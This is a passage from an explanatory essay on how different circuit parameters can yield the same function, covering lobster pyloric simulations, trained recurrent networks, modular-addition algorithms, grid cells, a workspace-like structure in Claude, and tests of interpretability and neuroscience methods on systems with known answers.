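A small cluster of neurons in the lobster produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach. Three kinds of neuron fire in turn: a pacemaker group, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested how precisely nature has to set such a circuit's parts. They simulated it with one model neuron of each kind and seven inhibitory synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Each synapse could have one of five strengths, or one of six if it led to PY, which gave

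5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

They simulated all of them.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The three neurons burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| 15 measures of timing also fall within the range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

All 150 combinations of model neurons could produce the realistic rhythm. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range, from zero to strong enough to keep the receiving neuron silent. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak in the circuits that worked, and it is also weak in real lobsters.

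Nearly 98% of the circuits failed, so the parts can vary only if they compensate for one another. Averaging measurements across animals can therefore produce a model that doesn't work. For example, if a circuit works when the product of two strengths is 9, one animal could have strengths of 1 and 9, another could have 9 and 1, and both would be healthy. A model built from the averages, 5 and 5, would have a product of 25 and fail.

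The simulations show what is possible rather than what happens in lobsters, but Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the density of ion channels in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. Model parameters can vary widely even when the rhythm is more tightly constrained. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a set of model circuits all had the same firing order and similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values. Circuits with different parameters may still share weaknesses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 such circuits and found that changes to the synapses disrupt the rhythm less than changes to the neurons' own ion channels.

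Degeneracy also affects what researchers can conclude from a perturbation. Saini and Narayanan (2025), in *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation*, simulated the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus thought to make similar inputs more distinct. They built 20,000 networks that differed only in synaptic strengths, and just 47 separated similar inputs well. When they deleted one type of interneuron, the damage varied widely among those 47. Two laboratories that silence the same cell type in different animals could therefore get conflicting results even if neither makes a mistake.

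### What training tends to reproduce

Artificial networks allow a more thorough comparison. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine-wave generator and a version of the colour-and-motion task. The networks covered four designs, two nonlinearities, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with 30 random starts for each combination.

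The geometry of the networks' activity, or how the patterns for different inputs are arranged relative to each other, varied systematically with the design and the nonlinearity. The fixed points varied much less. For the three-bit memory, the researchers drew each network's fixed points as a diagram, with arrows from each saddle to the memories that activity reaches from it. These diagrams were very similar across designs. On the sine-wave task, networks of every design had one fixed point per frequency, with activity circling around it. On the third task, all designs had approximate line attractors, although the simplest design stored the running total along one direction and the gated designs spread it over many.

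For the three-bit memory, Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, because their method can only compare networks with equal numbers. The excluded networks were fewer than 10% of the total, but they are the most likely to have learned a different solution, so leaving them out weakens the result.

A larger doubt is whether the task or the training method produces the agreement. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained a network normally, then trained a second one on the same task with a penalty for resembling the first. The penalty was based on

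r² = 1 − min ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

Here X is the second network's activity, Y is the first network's, and the minimum is over all matrices M that could convert X into Y. If weighted sums of the second network's units can reproduce every unit of the first, r² is 1. The penalty excluded activity that directly drives the output, since two networks that give the same answers must share it.

Without the penalty, all 40 networks trained on the colour-and-motion task developed line attractors. With it, the second network solved the task using oscillations. It distinguished the two contexts by the shape of the path its activity took, and it didn't store the running total along a line of fixed points. Another penalised network remembered three bits without a stable point for each memory. Some of these solutions outperformed the usual ones when conditions were harder than in training. So these tasks don't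 require fixed-point attractors, although ordinary training tends to produce them. Nobody knows whether evolution and learning in animals have the same tendency. Qian and Pehlevan point out that activity in animals' brains often keeps changing while they remember something.

Ordinary training doesn't always produce a single solution either. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes tasks on which networks with identical settings reach qualitatively different solutions. Their outputs match on the training inputs but diverge on new ones. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026) examines 20 networks that learned to switch between four rhythms. In every network, the slowest rhythm had a distinct population of units, but the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms varied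 between training runs.

Huang and Rajan studied what makes solutions more or less alike in 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks. They compared the weights of two networks after matching their units as closely as possible. To compare behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors differed when a trial, or the delay within it, lasted twice as long as in training.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
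|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning here means how much training changes a network's internal activity instead of relying on what its random starting weights already provide. It helps explain the opposite effects in the first row. A hard task leaves fewer workable dynamics, but it also moves the weights farther from their starting values, and the weights of networks that started differently end up farther apart. Networks can therefore share a mechanism even when their weights look unrelated. Huang and Rajan suggest that neuroscientists could use the effect of task difficulty when they train animals. Networks trained to report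 which of two pulses was larger reached more similar solutions when they also had to report the size of the difference, and a similar requirement might do the same for animals.

### The clock and the pizza

Similar networks can learn different algorithms, even in the best-understood case. Nanda and colleagues found a method that *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the clock algorithm. The paper reports that networks with a similar structure often learn a different one, the pizza algorithm.

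Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, while the pizza algorithm takes the point halfway along the straight line between the two numbers. With a at angle wa and b at angle wb, that midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

It lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or exactly opposite if the first factor is negative. Opposite directions give the same answer, because doubling an extra half turn makes a full turn. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints in two opposite slices of the pizza. On a 12-hour clock:

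| Sum | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 30°, 60° | 45° | 0.97 | 90°, or 3 o'clock |
| 7 + 8 | 210°, 240° | 225° | 0.97 | 450° = 90°, or 3 o'clock |
| 4 + 11 | 120°, 330° | 45° | 0.26 | 90°, or 3 o'clock |
| 1 + 7 | 30°, 210° | None | 0 | None |

A network can find a midpoint by adding, without multiplying one number's sine by the other's cosine. Later units then have to treat opposite slices alike, which they can do with absolute values, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). The drawback is that when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, where no direction is better than any other. A network can solve this by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't opposite at another.

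The two algorithms can give the same answers but differ measurably, because at any one frequency only the pizza algorithm's score for the right answer depends on the difference a − b. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that networks switch sharply from one algorithm to the other as their width and the strength of their attention change. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can provide, so it makes sense that a network with weak attention wouldn't use the clock algorithm. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

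*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of a more abstract one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. This relies on 12 having the factors 3 and 4, and a prime such as 59 has no such factors. But a unit with frequency 15 repeats every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers, so it roughly indicates the remainder after division by 4. Units with other frequencies supply other approximate remainders, and together they identify the answer. The paper finds this pattern in a clock network and in a pizza network.

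The two accounts are compatible. Predicting which sums will be hard for a network requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, but the abstract description covers both and may be a better guide to what to look for in a new network.

### Rats that differ in mechanism

Animals trained on the same task can differ from one another as much as networks do. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan and colleagues (2025) trained many rats on a counterpart of the monkeys' colour-and-motion task. The rats heard a series of pulses, each from the left or right and high or low in pitch, and a cue indicated whether to judge location or pitch.

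If a pulse changes the activity by i, the network keeps s·i of the change, where s is the selection vector. The same pulse should count in context 1 and not in context 2. The difference in its lasting effect is

s₁·i₁ − s₂·i₂ = s̄·(i₁ − i₂) + (s₁ − s₂)·ī

where a bar marks the average over the two contexts. The last term is a change in the selection vector, as in the two-unit network described earlier. The other term is a change in the input, and this can take two forms. The input may change along the line where the network stores its decision, which has an immediate effect. Or it may change in another direction, and then it affects the decision only after the recurrent connections have acted on it. Pagan and colleagues showed that, under assumptions supported by data from both monkeys and rats, every network that performs the task uses some mixture of these three solutions.

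The rats all performed well, but their mixtures differed substantially. The theory also predicts a link between a rat's neural activity and its behaviour, which the data supported. If context works through the slower routes, an irrelevant pulse just before the decision can still affect the choice, because the network hasn't had time to discard it.

Trained networks varied less than the rats. According to Qian and Pehlevan, a large population of recurrent networks trained on this task occupied only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with the neural data. A researcher who trained a hundred such networks and found the same mechanism in each might wrongly conclude that the task requires it, when some of the rats use a different one. The result also makes it harder to determine what the prefrontal cortex does from Mante and colleagues' two monkeys.

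### When similar activity misleads

Since experimenters can rarely find an animal's fixed points, they usually compare models with brains by their activity. A common method, representational similarity analysis, needs no matching of units. For each pair of stimuli i and j, it measures how far apart the two patterns of activity are. It then correlates the distances in system A with those in system B:

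similarity = corr(Dᴬ, Dᴮ), with Dᵢⱼ = ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖

Here rᵢ is the activity of all recorded units for stimulus i. A score of 1 means that stimuli relatively far apart in one system are also relatively far apart in the other.

Two systems can have identical activity, and so a similarity score of 1, but compute different functions. For example, two networks could both have units that hold the numbers a and b, while one network outputs a and the other outputs b.

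The reverse error is just as easy to construct. Network A has one unit that holds the input x, and the network outputs x. Network B is the same except for a spare unit that affects nothing, whose activity is 10, 0 and 10 when x is 0, 1 and 2.

| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 10.05 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 10.05 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two networks compute x in exactly the same way, yet their similarity is −1, the lowest possible score.

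Both problems arise in practice. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a related measure to compare the geometry of activity across networks, trained networks sometimes resembled untrained ones more than they resembled trained networks with a different nonlinearity. The measure was more sensitive to the nonlinearity than to whether the network could do the task. Qian and Pehlevan had to design their penalty to avoid the spare-unit problem. If they had penalized representational similarity, the second network could have used the original solution in a few directions and filled the rest with irrelevant activity. Their measure avoids this by testing whether the first network's activity can be recovered from the second's, which irrelevant activity doesn't prevent.

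Huang and Rajan compared how activity changes instead of where it lies. For each network they fitted a table A that predicts the next moment's activity from the recent past, then computed

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. This is a better test of whether two systems share dynamics, though the fitted table, like other models based only on recordings, can absorb the influence of unrecorded areas.

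A match in activity is therefore most useful as a reason to investigate further. *Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* proposes starting from such a match, identifying which parts of the model produce it, and then testing whether the brain uses the mechanism those parts suggest.

### The dispute over grid cells

The best-known argument that uses artificial networks to explain the brain concerns grid cells. These neurons, in a region next to the hippocampus, fire whenever an animal reaches one of many places that together form a triangular grid across the floor. In 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, and separately Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind, trained recurrent networks to keep track of position from speed and direction. Some units developed grid-like patterns, although the networks were not explicitly trained to produce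 them. This suggested that brains and networks both develop grids because they are a good way to navigate.

In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed the claim that networks generally develop grid cells when they learn to track their position. They trained more than 11,000 networks. Most learned the task, but only about a tenth developed anything like grid cells. The outcome depended heavily on the output the networks were trained to produce. Networks trained to output plain coordinates tended not to form grids. Those that did form grids were typically trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each fire at one location. The simulated cells had an excited centre and an inhibited surround.

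A little arithmetic shows why the surround matters. We can describe any spatial pattern as a sum of waves, where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. A plain bump of width σ contains each wave with strength e^(−σ²k²/2), which is greatest for the longest waves, so no particular spacing stands out. Subtracting a wider bump gives

e^(−σ₁²k²/2) − e^(−σ₂²k²/2)

which is zero for infinitely long waves and greatest at one wavelength. For widths of 1 and 2, that wavelength is about 6.5, and doubling both widths doubles it. The researchers therefore influence the spacing of the grid when they choose the targets, so the spacing isn't an independent prediction about the brain.

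Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that this sensitivity was no surprise. In 2019 they had published a theory of which networks should form grids. According to the theory, a network needs suitable place cells and units whose activity can't be negative. Three waves at 120° to one another add up to a triangular grid with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5, while two waves at right angles make a square grid that ranges from 2 to −2. The triangular grid therefore loses less when negative activity is cut off. On this view, most of the 11,000 networks failed because they didn't meet known conditions.

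The theory explains when grids appear, which counters the criticism that the results were arbitrary, but it doesn't support the original inference. Real place cells fire over areas of different sizes, and often in several places. Schaeffer and colleagues found that grids tended to disappear when they made the simulated cells more realistic in these ways. Both sides' results imply that a need to navigate isn't enough to produce a grid. In 2023, Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues obtained grids with several spacings, as in real animals, without using place cells as targets. But their training goals came from theories of what grid cells are good for, such as keeping the activity for different positions well separated.

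### A workspace in Claude

A newer claim of convergence concerns deliberate thought. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised unconscious processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in their language model Claude, where they were looking for the counterpart of what people can put into words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

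Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words a pattern of activity inclines the model to say, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activity h changes the activity at the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 varied texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The score of every word is then W·norm(Jh), where W is the model's own table for turning final activity into words and norm rescales the activity. The averaging is essential because, in a question about spiders' legs, activity that represents "spider" may push the model towards saying "8". Over many unrelated texts that effect averages out, leaving the tendency to say "spider".

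Each word thus has a direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activity patterns that can be built from a few of these directions. At a typical moment about 25 directions were active, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activity. The number of separate ideas was smaller, because related words appear together. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once. The J-space had meaningful contents only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

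The J-space, though small, had a large influence on reasoning. When the model was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its J-space contained "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also split the model's representation of the unspoken step into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when they kept the J-space from changing in response.

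Other tasks bypassed the J-space. After the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

To disable the J-space more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each word, apart from those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still answered multiple-choice questions, found answers in a passage, and judged sentiment and grammar almost as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when they removed the directions across the widest band of layers. It also did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at analogies, ciphers, summaries, translation and sonnets. Its arithmetic suffered much less if it could write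 out its steps, presumably because it could then use the written steps in place of the workspace.

The division between flexible and automatic tasks is less clear than these examples suggest. Gurnee and colleagues admit that it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks will need the J-space. They propose calling a task "automatic" if it doesn't need the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need it true by definition. The evidence is strongest where they predicted the outcome beforehand, as in the language experiment.

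Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, assessed the likeness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark, but their comparison is mixed:

| Human workspace | Claude's J-space |
|---|---|
| People can report its contents | So can the model, though the lens selects for this |
| Many processes can read it | Many parts of the model read from it and write to it |
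| It holds about three or four items | It is also limited, but perhaps not in the same way |
| Information enters all at once or not at all | Later tests point this way, but don't fully establish it |
| It is thought to rely on neurons with long-distance connections | It has no units of its own and shares them with other content |
| Feedback loops sustain its activity | Each word takes one forward pass, without such loops |

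Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing whether entry into the workspace is all-or-none, so the Anthropic team fed the model a blend of two countries' names. In the early layers, the activity shifted smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, it settled on one country or the other. In discussing feedback, Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge that successive layers may play the part of successive moments, and that the model reads its own output as it writes. They consider Claude's lack of a body and of a lasting memory of events to be deeper differences. They also believe that a workspace with the right functions is all there is to consciousness, while Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

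Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution, one that any system converges on if it has to chain steps of reasoning and report on them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Claude and the human brain are alike. Claude learned from text written by people, who have workspaces and constantly describe what passes through them, so the two systems didn't arrive at the solution independently. The researchers also used the theory to decide what to look for. Dehaene and Naccache aren't detached judges, since they helped develop the theory and exchanged drafts and ideas with Anthropic, and Dehaene used Claude to help write the first version of their commentary. A better test would be to apply the lens to a network that had never seen human language, such as one that plays a board game, with moves in place of words.

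## Do the methods find the right answer when it is known?

Nobody has an independent account of how Claude reasons or how a monkey's prefrontal cortex selects evidence, so a wrong explanation of either may go unnoticed. Researchers can catch such errors by trying their methods on a system they already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

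### A chip as a model organism

The chip has 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. The Visual6502 team had photographed it under a microscope and traced every connection, producing a map accurate enough to simulate the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on this simulation and treated each game as a behaviour. They counted a spike each time a transistor turned on.

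An engineer can explain the chip at every level. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. An arithmetic unit then combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this explanation neuroscience's standard methods would recover.

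| Method | What it found | What an engineer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types, such as ones that hold a state and ones that invert a signal | There is only one physical type; the groups reflect local and wider circuitry |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five examples shown is directly related to that brightness |
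| Correlations | Weak between pairs, strong across a group of 64 | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
| Average activity of a region | Rhythms that differ from region to region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region from another's past | Some real influences, some errors | The true connections between regions |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

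For the lesions, Jonas and Kording forced a transistor permanently on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 stopped every game, 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. The cash register shows how a part can look specific to one behaviour. If its carry lever is broken, the register still adds 21 and 12 correctly but gets 89 and 12 wrong. Someone who tried only those two sums might conclude that the lever's job was to add 89 and 12.

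Variables can depend strongly on each other as a group even when each pair is only weakly correlated. For example, when an adder adds two binary digits, a and b, the last digit of the sum, s, is 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. If a and b are random, no two of a, b and s are correlated, yet only four of the eight possible patterns of the three ever occur. Neuroscientists have also found this combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group dependence in brains, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip produces the same statistics, although it consists only of switches.

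Jonas and Kording used Granger causality to estimate which regions of the chip influence which others. The method tests whether region X's past activity improves a prediction of region Y that already uses Y's own past. It correctly found that the decoder affects the chip's status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, where results collect. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

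The reduction to six components came closest to succeeding. However, Jonas and Kording chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They recognised the components by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and neuroscientists have no such list for a brain.

### How much of the criticism survives

One can object that no good neuroscientist would run a series of standard analyses without a hypothesis. Jonas and Kording concede much of the point, describing their use of the methods as naive and acknowledging that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They also simulated only the first seconds of each game, so many of the chip's operations do not appear in the data. The lesions would have been far more informative if the chip had run a program that repeated one operation, such as addition, because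 damage to an adder would then produce wrong sums instead of a game that fails to start.

A chip also differs from a brain in several ways. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved rather than being engineered. Jonas and Kording agree that we should hesitate to generalise, but point out that most of the differences make the chip easier to analyse, since it is deterministic, has one kind of part and allows any experiment.

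The study's lasting result is that a tuning curve, a regional rhythm or a component that follows a known variable is not enough to establish what a part does, because the chip yields all three and they are misleading or uninformative. This applies to brains too, because the inference does not depend on the system being a chip. The study gives weaker support to its broader suggestion that current methods may fall short regardless of the amount of data. It had plenty of data but little variety, and it did not test methods that use a proposed algorithm to predict the effect of a specific intervention. The wiring diagram was also a kind of success, because nobody could have simulated the chip without it.

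### How many units must be recorded together?

Jonas and Kording could record every transistor, but experimenters record only a small fraction of a brain. In *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks from Many Partial Recordings*, Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019) measured how much missing units matter in two networks that classify handwritten digits, one with four hidden layers of 128 units and the other with seven layers of 128 to 512 units. They simulated recordings of random subsets of one layer, usually ten subsets, and trained a new network to predict the classifier's outputs from them. Where a recording lacked a unit, they filled in the unit's average activity, which worked better than a more elaborate method.

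When each recording covered about 20% of a layer (26 of 128 units), the predictions were nearly as accurate as with the whole layer. One small subset was not enough, but for the same total amount of data, using many different small subsets could largely make up for recording few units at a time. This is useful for experimenters who can point a laser at one group of neurons after another.

The figure of 20% won't apply to a brain. If a layer's activity depends on ten underlying variables, ten suitable units may determine the rest, whether the layer has 128 units or 100,000. The number of units needed therefore depends on how complicated the activity is, and digits are simple. When Arani and colleagues predicted the speed and direction of a monkey's hand from 172 neurons in premotor cortex, accuracy rose with the number of neurons without levelling off. They also count a system as understood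 if they can predict its outputs, which is a lenient test because their substitute network could pass it while computing the outputs in a different way.

### Planting a circuit in a transformer

To test whether a method finds the right parts, researchers need a network whose parts they know. One source is Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. Compiled networks have no superposition, and most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on them might still fail on a trained network.

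Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained transformers to implement a known algorithm in a chosen circuit. During training they made interchange interventions, copying the activity of part of the circuit from a run on one input into a run on another, and penalised the network unless its output changed as the algorithm's did. A network can meet this requirement even if parts outside the circuit affect its output. Suppose part A computes 3x + 2 as planned, but the network also has parts B = x and C = −x, and outputs A + B + C. For x = 1 it outputs 5, as it should. Copying in A from a run with x = 2 gives 8, again as planned. But copying in B from that run gives 6, although B should have no effect. The researchers therefore added a second penalty for any change in output caused by interventions on parts outside the circuit. In networks trained without this penalty, some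 of those parts did affect the output.

They built 86 such networks and used the first 16 to score five circuit-finding methods. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A leading method was ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It automates what researchers had done by hand, using interventions to decide which connections to keep. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically tied with ACDC, but plain edge attribution patching did poorly.

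Those last two methods probably differ because they estimate an effect differently. The plain version uses the slope of the output at the current activity. Suppose the output is tanh(10h) and h is 1. Changing h to −1 would move the output from 1 to −1, a change of 2, but the curve is so flat at h = 1 that the slope predicts a change of less than a millionth. Integrated gradients average the slope over the whole path from 1 to −1 and get the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues found very small slopes in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks until every intervention gave the planned result.

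ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, a rival method, on the planted circuits (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which used circuits found by hand, had not shown which method was better.

The planted networks have a similar spread of weights to trained networks, and they are closer to trained networks than compiled ones are in how circuit-finding methods behave on them. But they are tiny, and each runs a single algorithm. Most of their plans also assign each step to one attention head or one layer of units, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces of a language model typically span several heads. Training these networks involved interventions, which may favour methods that also use them. And when Gupta and colleagues set the activity of parts outside the circuit to zero, instead of copying it from another input, the output changed. Either the circuits are not quite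 what they planned, or zeroing is an unreliable test, as many researchers already believe. These benchmarks are therefore more useful for showing that a method is bad than that it is good.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on four language models with up to 8 billion parameters, as well as on one network with a planted circuit. Nobody knows the language models' true circuits, so the benchmark measures faithfulness:

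f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the network's preference for the right answer over the answer to a contrasting input. N is the whole network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit taken from a run on the contrasting input, and ∅ is the network with every part taken from that run. If m is 4 for N, 2 for C and −4 for ∅, then f is 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts that lower m, so a circuit meant to explain everything the network does should score as close to 1 as possible. Mueller and colleagues combine the scores of circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, to avoid rewarding a lucky choice of size.

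Methods based on attribution, and methods that learn which connections to mask, found the best circuits. In a second contest, to find the part of the activity that carries a given variable, distributed alignment search performed best. This method is supervised. Researchers tell it which variable to look for, and it searches for directions in the activity that, when replaced, have the effect that changing the variable should have. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, entrants did particularly well at finding circuits when they combined several methods or discarded components whose effects were unstable.

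### Recovering known dynamics

Neuroscientists who fit dynamical models to recordings have a similar set of tests. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) train recurrent networks on five tasks, including the three-bit memory and control of a simulated arm, and generate artificial spikes from the networks' units. Other researchers can fit a model to the spikes and compare it with the network that produced them, much as in the teacher-student test of connectome models. The team first released the tests in 2025 as the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*.

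A linear model failed on the three-bit memory because a linear system can't have eight separate stable points. Nonlinear models with only two internal variables also fitted poorly. Models with more variables, up to 64, reproduced the spikes well, but the larger ones contained more activity with no counterpart in the true network, so a good fit to the data does not rule out such spurious activity.

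Choosing the model that best fits the firing rates can even favor one that is less like the true network. In another task, the true network remembers a stimulus by shifting the timing of an oscillation. As Versteeg and colleagues enlarged the fitted model, the variance it explained in the firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the share of the model's internal activity that the true network could account for fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The fitted model seemed to store the stimulus in the neurons' average firing rates instead of in the oscillation's timing.

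Unknown inputs cause the most serious failure. Suppose a neuron's activity x jumps from 0 to 1 after a brief pulse and stays there. In one model, the pulse pushes x to a stable point at 1, where the recurrent connections hold it. In another, x follows τ dx/dt = −x + u, and the fitting method infers an outside input u that stays at 1. Both models reproduce x, but only the first stores a memory of the pulse. When Versteeg and colleagues' models had to infer the inputs to the three-bit memory, some matched the network's activity almost perfectly but had none of the right fixed points. Only models with accurate inferred inputs recovered the fixed points, and there is no established way to check inferred inputs when the true ones are unknown. These results strengthen the doubt about the fixed points that Jamkhandi and colleagues inferred in monkeys' motor cortex. Versteeg and colleagues expect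 that solving the problem will require recordings from several brain areas at once, together with perturbations.

*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) tested measures of similarity on simulations with known attractors. A measure based on fitted dynamics, like the one Huang and Rajan used, was more robust to noise than measures based only on geometry.

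These test cases are closer to a brain than a chip is, but they make the task easier in two ways. The networks compute with firing rates and the spikes come afterwards, so spike timing plays no part in the computation. The simulated neurons also reflect the network's internal activity in the simple way that standard models assume.

### Trying a method on a random network

Researchers can also test a method on data where there is nothing to find. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significant by chance.

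*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) brings this control to artificial networks by giving them random weights. It trains linear probes on a language model and on 100 randomised copies, then computes

p = (1 + k) / 101

where k is the number of copies whose probes do at least as well as the real one. If no copy does, p is about 0.01.

| What the probe reads | Layers that beat guessing | Layers that beat the random copies |
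|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | All | None |
| A word's part of speech | All | Middle layers |
| The location of a named place | All | The last layers |

Random networks do well because much of the information is already in the words. Even random weights give "wonderful" and "dreadful" different codes, and random layers mix these codes without erasing them, as randomly connected neurons do with the variables they receive. In the test of place names, the random copies kept the model's trained codes for words. Those codes alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and random layers lowered this only to about 38%. A layer that fails the control may still contain the information, but the probe's success is not evidence that training put it there.

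Other methods have failed the same control in studies that *The Dead Salmons* reviews. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classification, can still look plausible when the network's weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in random transformers. Sutter and colleagues proved that causal abstraction can match even random networks to an algorithm. Readable features and successful matches are therefore weak evidence until researchers show that a random network does worse. A prediction of a new error, like the one Gao and colleagues made about long lists of brackets, is much harder to get from a network that has learned nothing.

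Neuroscientists can't randomise the synapses of a living animal. They can shuffle trial labels or compare recordings from before and after learning, but evolution and experience have already organised even an untrained mouse's brain.

More than one explanation can pass the control. In the max(A, B) network, where both parts copy an input of 0 or 1, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. But if we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1 while the circuit {B} still predicts 0, which rules out {B}. The same test on B rules out {A}, leaving {A, B}. We knew which interventions to try here, but in a large network a backup part may act only on certain inputs, and finding the interventions that would reveal it is still an open problem.

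## When does a description count as understanding?

Several circuits can reproduce the output of max(A, B), so a good account of a network has to do more than reproduce its output. Researchers disagree about how much more. *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, a 2002 essay by Yuri Lazebnik, imagines biologists studying a radio by sorting its parts by appearance and removing them to see what stops working. They could learn which parts matter, but they still couldn't repair a radio whose parts are all present and badly tuned. An engineer could, because engineers have a formal language for describing what each part does and how the parts fit together.

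### Six units as a test case

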